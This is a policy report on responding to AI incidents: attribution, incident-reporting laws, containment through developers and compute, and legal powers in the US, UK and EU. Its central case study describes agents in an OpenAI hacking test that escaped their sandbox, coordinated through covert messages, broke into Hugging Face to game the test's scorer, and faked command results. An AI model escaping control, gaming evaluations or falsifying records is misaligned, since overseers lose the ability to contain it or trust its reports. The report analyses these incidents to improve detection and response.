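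Knowing that AI was involved mainly changes how responders work. If software is carrying out thousands of actions an hour, people reading logs by hand will fall behind, so it makes sense to use AI for the analysis. AI involvement also determines whether a law on AI incidents applies. Speed and volume can suggest an AI agent, and some malicious software contacts a language model while it runs, which leaves a trace. A single fraudulent email provides much less evidence, since a fluent person could have written it.

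Once investigators trace harm to a hosted model, its developer can suspend the account or shut the model down, search its records for other victims, and correct the safeguard that failed. None of this works for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own machine, but defenders can still study the model to learn what else it can do.

The last question, who directed the system, matters for arrests, lawsuits and sanctions, and for the deterrence that depends on them. It is often the hardest to answer, because a developer's records lead to an account that may be registered under a false identity. With autonomous agents, there may also be nobody who directed them to do harm. The police then have no criminal to look for, and the question becomes which organisation was responsible for controlling the agents.

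### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much time can pass between these answers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to an isolated environment. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find material that would help them pass the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

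| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service. Others find such messages the next day, and a shared message board develops. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time an OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
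| 5 July | After the internal service fails, responders discover that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 7–8 July | The hacking tests resume, and agents get back onto the internet within about a day. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out. |
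| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are probably investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role. |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, publish an independent investigation. |

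*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* gives the date Hugging Face shut the agents out, and a source linked in CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* gives the date of the investigation.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion in about two days, which is quick compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days for detection alone. But according to OpenAI, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control in several of the company's computer clusters. They also downloaded four private collections of source code. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among the company's improvements an alarm that reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

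When Hugging Face published that disclosure, it could answer only whether AI was involved. The attack involved many thousands of actions spread over short-lived computing environments, which suggested autonomous agents. The company didn't know whether the agents ran on an open-weight model or on a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had defeated. Even so, it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

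Those measures protected Hugging Face but couldn't stop the agents at their source. The tests at OpenAI continued, and on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the intruders out, agents gained high-level access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including access keys. To end the activity everywhere, someone had to find out which system was behind it.

Each company had evidence that the other lacked. Hugging Face had a log of the attack and found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI had the agents' messages and records of what they had done. The companies were in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking about its own data and had not yet recognised its agents' part in the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again to warn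 it. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which allowed both companies to connect the agents to the attack.

### Which link was slow

Attribution was the slowest step after the break-in. It took nine days, about seven of them after Hugging Face had contained the attack. But the more harmful delay happened earlier, inside OpenAI. Its monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, and its responders correctly traced the activity to a hacking test. So OpenAI had detected the behaviour and knew its source, but failed at deciding what to do about it.

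The alert of 27 June may have looked less alarming at the time than it does in hindsight, and stopping a test whenever an agent does something odd would make testing very slow. Resuming the tests on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. They had repaired the flaw the agents used, but the agents soon found another. OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. It is now setting rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a test to stop.

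In a September 2026 letter, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks.

Most of this timeline rests on OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face's disclosure agrees with it where the two overlap, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. Three outside researchers carried out a narrower investigation, spending a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they studied about 1,300 records of agents' work, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week, and 700 joined the attack. The researchers took no payment. Under their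 agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or how well the company responded.

The researchers could read the agents' reasoning, so they could determine who directed the attack better than they could have from a log of commands. No human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The researchers attribute roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had developed for public use, and most of the rest to an internal research model.

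In more than 7% of the records, agents had deliberately made a command appear to produce a false result. The examples the researchers saw were easy to spot, and they found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original records. But the finding is worrying for future investigations, because tracing harm to a hosted model depends on its developer's records being accurate, and these agents were already trying to change them.

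### What developers must report

The European Union, California and New York have each written laws that require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, so that information about them doesn't stay inside one company.

The EU's AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident.

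| Place | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
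| California | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to the authorities if there is an imminent threat to life |
| New York | Safety incidents, under a framework that largely follows California's | The state, which is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

California requires developers to report only a narrow category of incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the category covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) puts catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By these descriptions, developers wouldn't have to report a $500 million theft that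 injured no one. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state official said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The public learned of OpenAI's role because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Suppose all three duties had been in force and had covered the attack. OpenAI established its models' involvement on 20 July, so New York's report would have been due on 23 July, the EU's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. All three dates fall after Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. None of the deadlines would have helped the victim, because each is counted from when somebody discovers the incident or the model's part in it.

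If the alert of 27 June had counted as a reportable incident, New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June and the EU's on 2 July, both more than a week before the break-in. California's would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the break-in began. The definition of an incident and the event that starts the reporting period can therefore matter more than the number of days allowed. Other companies have a chance to prepare if the duty to report begins when agents escape from a test, but if it begins with an injury or death, the report can only help later victims.

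The deadlines are short enough for slow harms. Espionage in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, so another 15 days adds only about an eighth to the delay. But agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in 13 hours, and an infectious disease could pass through several rounds of transmission in 15 days.

### What happens after a report

A report produces a response only if someone who receives it can understand it and act on it. California's confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts reports from the public as well as developers, so a victim who suspects an AI system doesn't have to wait for its developer to report it. But as CalMatters (2025) reported before the law took effect, nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request. They go to the legislature and the governor, possibly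 with trade secrets removed, and the first official summary is due in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but other possible victims may hear nothing unless the state warns them.

A lack of expertise can also limit investigations. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident showed a need for better information-sharing rules. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, they say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened, and that as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. METR has also called for independent investigations. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

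California has begun to revise its approach. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked for stricter rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

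Specialists consider it worthwhile both to report incidents and to plan responses to them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank improvements in AI security. Sharing information about incidents came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, while plans for responding to incidents came third in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for companies that could profit from parts of the agenda, which the paper discloses. The two measures also depend on each other. An agency with no plan may leave a report unread over a weekend, while one with a duty officer and a list of organisations to warn could alert the next possible victim the same day.

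## Containing an AI system through its developer and its computing power

Once investigators have traced harm to a hosted model, its developer can usually act before any court or police force, because every request passes through servers the developer controls. If the developer can't or won't act, the company that owns the chips can cut off the computing power. Both companies are often in a different country from the victim, so most governments have to persuade a foreign company to contain the system.

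### What a developer can switch off

A developer has four main ways to stop a hosted model from doing harm. The times below are rough estimates, measured from when the developer decides to act.

| Measure | Likely speed | Cost to legitimate users | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close accounts | Minutes to hours | Small, unless the developer closes the wrong accounts | The user opens new accounts or moves to another model |
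| Restrict functions or access | Hours for a simple block, weeks if the model needs retraining | Moderate, since everyone who relied on the function loses it | Users find a way round the block |
| Return to an earlier model | Hours to days, if the developer has kept the old version ready | Moderate, since users lose improvements and some of their software may break | The earlier model has the same flaw |
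| Withdraw the model | Hours to a day | Severe | Attackers have a copy or a good substitute |

Closing accounts causes the least disruption, but it works only if the user can't easily come back. Suppose a developer takes 24 hours to spot each new account a criminal opens, and the criminal needs one hour to open another. The criminal then has access 96% of the time. If the developer spotted each account within an hour, access would fall to 50%. If identity checks made the criminal wait a week for each new account, access would fall to about 12%, even if detection still took 24 hours.

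A developer can restrict a model's functions, for example by stopping it from running code or browsing the web. This is quicker if the developer has already divided the model's permissions finely enough that staff can remove one and leave the rest. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among improvements to AI security. A developer can also limit who uses a model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public at launch. A limit at launch disrupts users less than one imposed later, when people have come to rely on the model.

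In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after three days because it had made ChatGPT too eager to agree with its users. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the chatbot reinforced people's doubts and sometimes encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI blamed several changes in training that had worked badly together. The earlier version was safe to return to because the update had introduced the fault. Rolling back a model that can help with a cyberattack may not remove the danger, because the version from a few months earlier may be able to do much the same.

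The clearest case of withdrawal began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way round the models' safeguards, that let people use them to search for flaws in software. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide to be sure of complying (Siddiqui, 2026, *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*). It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Knowing more about its customers might have allowed a narrower response.

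*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on them. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a model worldwide within about a day. It is much less clear whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic called it disproportionate and argued that the flaw was minor and that other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had it too. If other models did have the flaw, an attacker could have switched to one of them.

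When a problem arises during training or testing, the developer can stop that work instead. OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cybersecurity concerns. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing further incidents involving its agents, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). Pausing has little effect on the public, because customers keep the models they already have. But it doesn't bring back agents that have already left the test environment, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

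### When hospitals and power grids depend on the model

Withdrawing a model becomes more dangerous as more essential services rely on it. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to running the US power grid, transport and communications. They expect it to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks since. AI also needs the electricity, water and telecommunications that it increasingly helps to manage, so a failure in AI or in these services can spread to the other.

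The harm a shutdown would do affects whether anyone will order it. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals using a model do $5 million of damage a day, and that withdrawing it would cost legitimate users $20 million a day. Withdrawing the model would then do more harm than leaving it on. If most users had a tested fallback that reduced their total losses to $2 million a day, withdrawal would be worthwhile. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that in much larger emergencies, leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know society can withstand it.

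A hospital's fallback might be a second AI supplier or a paper procedure that staff practise regularly. A second supplier helps only if its service doesn't run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre. It also needs spare capacity, since thousands of other customers may switch to it on the same day. A paper procedure avoids these problems but is slower, and it stops working once the people who know it have left.

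Gruetzemacher recommends that an automatic cut-off disconnect the AI system if the cut-off itself fails or someone tampers with it. This is sensible for a chatbot, but disconnecting a system that monitors patients or balances a power grid is safe only if something else takes over immediately.

Armed forces have a further reason to resist a sudden shutdown. A US memorandum of June 2026 tells departments to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American troops depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This protects soldiers from losing a tool in the middle of an operation, but if the system is causing harm, getting approval slows the response. The memorandum also calls for models from several suppliers, which should make it easier to do without any one of them.

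### What remains after an open-weight release

None of the four measures works on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own machine. The developer has no account to close, and the user can remove restrictions through further training. A corrected version doesn't replace the copies people already have, so if Z.ai published a version of GLM-5.3 with stronger safeguards, anyone who had downloaded the original could keep using it.

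The websites that distribute model weights can still take them down. If they do so within hours of release, few copies may exist. After a month, a takedown mainly hinders people who haven't downloaded the model and don't know where else to find it.

Companies that run open-weight models as an online service have more influence. They can close accounts, restrict functions or stop offering the model, much as its developer could have done. Many users depend on these companies because the largest models need expensive hardware. But a customer turned away by one company can go to another, so these measures work only if most companies, including those abroad, act together. Cloud companies that only rent out machines can also cut off a customer, provided they learn what the customer is running.

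Everyone else can only defend themselves. Victims can still secure their own networks, and they can download the model and use it to look for further weaknesses in those networks.

The permanence of an open-weight release hinders responders, but it also protects legitimate users from a distant company's or government's decision to switch a model off. A foreign hospital that had adopted Fable 5 would have lost it overnight in June 2026, whatever its own government wanted. If the hospital had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have kept working.

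### Using computing power to stop a system

Compute oversight means monitoring or restricting the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. People usually discuss it as a way to control who can build powerful models, but it can also help in an emergency.

Suppose that AI agents have escaped from a test and are running on rented servers. If the authorities know where the large computing clusters are, they know which companies to call. If those companies have checked their customers' identities, they can say who is paying for the servers. They may also notice unusual use, such as a new customer copying very large files that could be model weights, or chips working at full capacity with nobody paying for them. Someone with the authority can then order the company to stop the programs running on those servers. Each ability depends on the one before it, so an order to stop is useless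 if nobody knows which machines it should cover.

The United States briefly had rules for the first two of these abilities. The October 2023 executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. It also required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which such a cluster could complete in about 12 days at full speed. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

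His administration's own plan, the US *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), suggests exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, mainly to keep them out of rival countries, and calls for including AI in plans for responding to cyber incidents. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), considers the plan an ambitious start, but high-level and unclear about who would have the authority to carry it out. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

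Elsewhere, the rules mostly concern developers and services. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission should learn that a large model exists, but not where every copy is running. China treats AI security incidents as emergencies, alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for companies that offer generative AI services.

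Much of the existing oversight is therefore commercial. Cloud companies check payment details, look for fraud and can cut off customers who break their terms of service. They do this mainly to protect their own business, and a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints may attract little attention. Governments can sometimes force a shutdown, as the US did with Anthropic, but that order went to a developer and rested on export controls. Whether a government could give such an order to a cloud company, and how quickly, depends on its legal powers.

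### What compute oversight misses

Oversight of this kind covers large training runs and services with many users, because both need large numbers of chips, but it misses a capable model running on a few chips. A leading AI chip in 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A group of 64, the minimum recommended for Kimi K3, could therefore perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁶, which is about 1,600 times less than the reporting threshold in the American order of 2023. With chips ten times faster, the group would still be about 160 times below the threshold. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. The computing power needed to reach any fixed level of ability also keeps falling, so attackers will need fewer chips over time.

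Stopping a workload also helps only while the harm still needs computation. A fraud that uses thousands of AI agents to talk to victims ends when the agents stop. But if a model has already explained to someone how to make a pathogen, turning off the chips afterwards does not stop that person from making it. So compute oversight is better suited to containing mass fraud, large automated cyberattacks and runaway agents than to containing biological weapons.

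Privacy is another difficulty, because a cloud company might have to look at medical records, trade secrets or a journalist's files to know what a customer is doing. It could instead monitor only electricity use, chip activity and network traffic. The company could then distinguish a large training run from an ordinary website, but it would learn little about whether the customer's purpose is harmful.

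Such monitoring would probably raise many false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 of 10,000 large workloads are harmful, and that a monitoring system flags 80% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It would flag 4 harmful workloads and about 100 innocent ones. Automatically stopping every flagged workload would disrupt about 25 innocent workloads for each harmful one stopped. Calling the customer first would avoid most of that disruption, but it would delay the response somewhat and might alert the culprit.

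A government that can stop any large workload could also use that power against a political opponent, a newspaper or a company that has displeased it. The order to Anthropic lends some support to this worry, since it ended access for customers everywhere and, according to the company, came with little initial documentation. Large cloud companies would gain power too, because some of them develop AI themselves and would collect information about their competitors. Governments could reduce these risks by making emergency orders expire after a few days unless a court renews them. Reviewing an order afterwards doesn't delay the emergency response, but it can't undo the disruption. It also doesn't help countries without large data centres, which have little computing power to oversee and must depend on decisions made elsewhere.

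### The order of containment and who carries it out

Loss of control is the hardest case for containment, and several researchers have tried to plan for it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides the response into detection, escalation and containment, and finds gaps in all three.

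Governments and developers have no shared list of warning signs for detecting an incident, and open-weight models make detection harder. There is no clear threshold for escalating an incident to an emergency response. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough to contain an AI system, and any containment measure may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

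Somani and colleagues say developers should act first by preparing fast and flexible containment measures, writing rules for raising the alarm, and practising them. They say governments should agree on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources, consider making incident reports mandatory, and protect employees who report dangers. Developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes should coordinate with one another and with their counterparts abroad.

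Gruetzemacher's containment measures target what an AI system needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, robots, industrial production and electricity. He lists these roughly by how much shutting each one down would harm everyone else, and sorts the measures into three classes by severity. The last column of the table below combines his remarks on authorisation with information on who controls each kind of infrastructure.

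| Class | If the AI system resists | If the loss of control is accidental | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast agents can act, compulsory human checks | The developer or the data centre's operator |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down clusters and parts of networks, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks | Cloud and network companies, under government orders |
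| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off electricity and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Infrastructure operators, on the authority of the highest political leaders |

Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump between the first two classes rather than a steady climb. An AI system that has escaped from one data centre has probably spread copies to many others, so shutting down two or three more is unlikely to be enough. A government may therefore have to switch within hours from leaving matters to the developer to giving orders to a whole industry. Measures in class 1 also depend on the system running on infrastructure the authorities can control, so they may fail if it has spread to home computers or to data centres in an uncooperative country.

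Before anyone lifts the restrictions, responders have to remove the danger, a step Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. He suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" until checks are complete. He also discusses a proposal for AI programs that would hunt down the rogue system, but notes that such a program might need to be as unconstrained as its target. The surest method would be to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected permanently, which he thinks governments would accept only after enormous damage.

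*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts more weight on acting beforehand. It recommends limiting where people deploy an AI system, what tools it can reach and what it may do without permission. These limits would help with the problem of dependence, since a hospital can more easily switch off an AI system that can only advise staff than one that controls the equipment.

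This is still largely planning. RAND has begun to rehearse parts of it in a series of exercises, Day After AGI, in which participants play the US president's senior security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not whether a shutdown would work against an AI system that resists it. The lack of a threshold for escalation is perhaps the most urgent gap, because it affects mild incidents as well as catastrophic ones. For example, OpenAI failed to act on its own alert before the attack on Hugging Face.

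### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

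The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by the same date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

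These commitments could speed up the early steps of a response. A safety team that doesn't depend on the success of a test may be quicker to recommend stopping it, and an auditor may find a faulty alarm before an incident occurs. Staff can also take a warning to the board committee if their managers have dismissed it.

But the accord covers little of what happens after someone raises the alarm. The published terms don't commit any company to stopping a model within a set time, warning possible victims or keeping an earlier version ready. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The Chinese companies that develop most of the leading open-weight models haven't signed. Neither have Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud businesses would be important in any attempt to cut off computing power.

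The audits may also vary in quality, and Stan points out that no date has been set for finishing them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to conduct the audits or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it omits the main risks. Desai's own firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does lack these definitions. A useful audit of response capacity would include an unannounced drill that measures how long the company takes to reach a complete stop after an alert, and how many of its customers can keep working afterwards.

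## Legal powers and how fast governments can use them

Voluntary commitments help only while a company wants to keep them. If a developer or cloud company refuses to contain a system, or denies that anything is wrong, a government needs a legal power to make it act. Using that power takes from hours to years, which adds to the response time.

### From a power to a result

A legal order has to get through six steps:

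1. A law must authorise the order. If no law does, the legislature has to pass one.
2. The situation must meet the law's trigger, such as a threat of serious damage to human welfare, and officials need evidence that it does.
3. Whoever the law names must decide. This may be a minister, a regulator or a judge, and the law may require them to consult others first.
4. Officials must serve the order, which means delivering it formally to a company that has to obey it and is technically able to.
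5. The company must comply.
6. The order must survive any challenge, since a court may suspend it while deciding whether it is lawful.

How fast a government can act usually depends most on whether it already has the legal power it needs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the rules that told people in England to stay at home took effect on 26 March 2020, three days after the prime minister announced them. Ministers could sign them without waiting for a vote because a 1984 public-health law already gave them the power. Around the same time, Parliament passed the new Coronavirus Act in six days, because nearly everyone agreed that there was an emergency and officials had drafted much of the bill years earlier for an influenza pandemic.

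Six days would be too slow for some AI incidents, since OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Parliament can pass a law in a day, as it did for the steel industry in April 2025, but only once ministers have recognised the problem and drafted a bill. Laws passed in a hurry are also easy to misapply. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 cases charged under the Coronavirus Act and found that all 44 charges were wrong.

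A government may have a legal power ready and still be unable to use it quickly. If the law requires proof that a particular model caused the harm, officials can't act until investigators have traced it to that model, which took nine days after the Hugging Face break-in. Officials can act sooner, and on weaker evidence, if the law requires only a serious risk of harm.

Companies can take anywhere from about a day to several years to comply with a government order. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models within about a day of an order from the US government. In October 2022, Britain ordered telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks, and gave them until the end of 2027 because they had to replace hardware across the country. A company can switch off a hosted model quickly, unless a hospital or power company has built its operations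 around it.

Even if a government issues an order quickly, a court can block it. A US federal judge can do so within days, sometimes within hours. But the main US export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual form of judicial review, so companies have fewer ways to get such orders suspended. In the European Union, an order stays in force during a legal challenge unless the court decides otherwise.

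### The United Kingdom: powers still in Parliament

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. Gevao explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the centre considered the existing safeguards fragile because they depend heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies. It wanted a law that would let the government demand information from these companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. The report contains 34 proposals, according to TIME, and assumes that ministers may have to act within hours.

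Britain has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage. Ministers could probably use it to order a British data centre to switch off a machine, but it is much less likely to work against a developer in California. The government didn't use these powers even during the pandemic, so officials have no experience of using them. A UK Government (2026) progress report says ministers have asked for views ahead of a review of the Act.

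Most of the new powers under discussion are in the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, whose progress has been slow. The government announced the bill in July 2024 (National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC) and introduced it to Parliament on 12 November 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *The UK’s proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). In May 2026 the government carried it over into the next session (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, 28 months after the announcement, the House of Commons was considering changes made by the House of Lords (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). The bill is about cybersecurity in general, and AI provisions were added along the way.

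*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes the bill's most forceful proposed power, which wasn't designed for AI in particular. It comes from amendments in August that adapt the law Britain used against Huawei. A senior minister could order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport, health and data centres, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products, or disable and remove those already installed.

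This design avoids the problem that a British minister may struggle to enforce an order against a foreign developer. The minister can easily enforce one against a British water company that uses the developer's model. Such an order is enough if the model is failing inside the company's systems, but it doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack the company, because the order doesn't bind the criminal.

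Ministers have been less willing to take powers over AI models themselves. Members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would have covered data centres as well. On 4 September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A week later the government rejected the "kill switch", arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use it elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, relaying a BBC report).

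That is a good argument against relying on a kill switch to stop foreign attackers, but a weaker one against having a kill switch at all. Some dangerous systems will run in British data centres or control British equipment, and a domestic order would work on those.

On 12 October the government announced measures on AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes both decisions and intentions, which the table lists separately.

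| Measure | Status on 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Decided. The government is extending two pilots that helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities |
| Testing the latest models at the AI Security Institute | Under way |
| Working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents | Work has begun at the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, with no finished plan |
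| Changing the cyber bill and related rules to cover AI risks, including loss of control | Being explored |
| Identifying and reporting near misses | Being explored |
| Supporting methods to verify developers' claims about their systems | Details promised in the coming months |

The measures the government has decided on improve defence and knowledge, but none lets a minister stop a model. The work on agents is perhaps the most relevant to how fast ministers can use legal powers, because the government acknowledges that an incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies it is organised to handle.

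One of the explored ideas moved forward quickly. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. But Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that industry consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) would have to follow. So parts of the bill won't be usable as soon as it becomes law.

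A separate AI law of the kind the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted looks unlikely for now. On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models and that no single country could pass one (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

### The European Union: five years to build a power

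The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct authority over developers that the British government lacks, but that authority took more than five years to put in place.

| Date | Event | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | None |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on its content | 2 years 8 months |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
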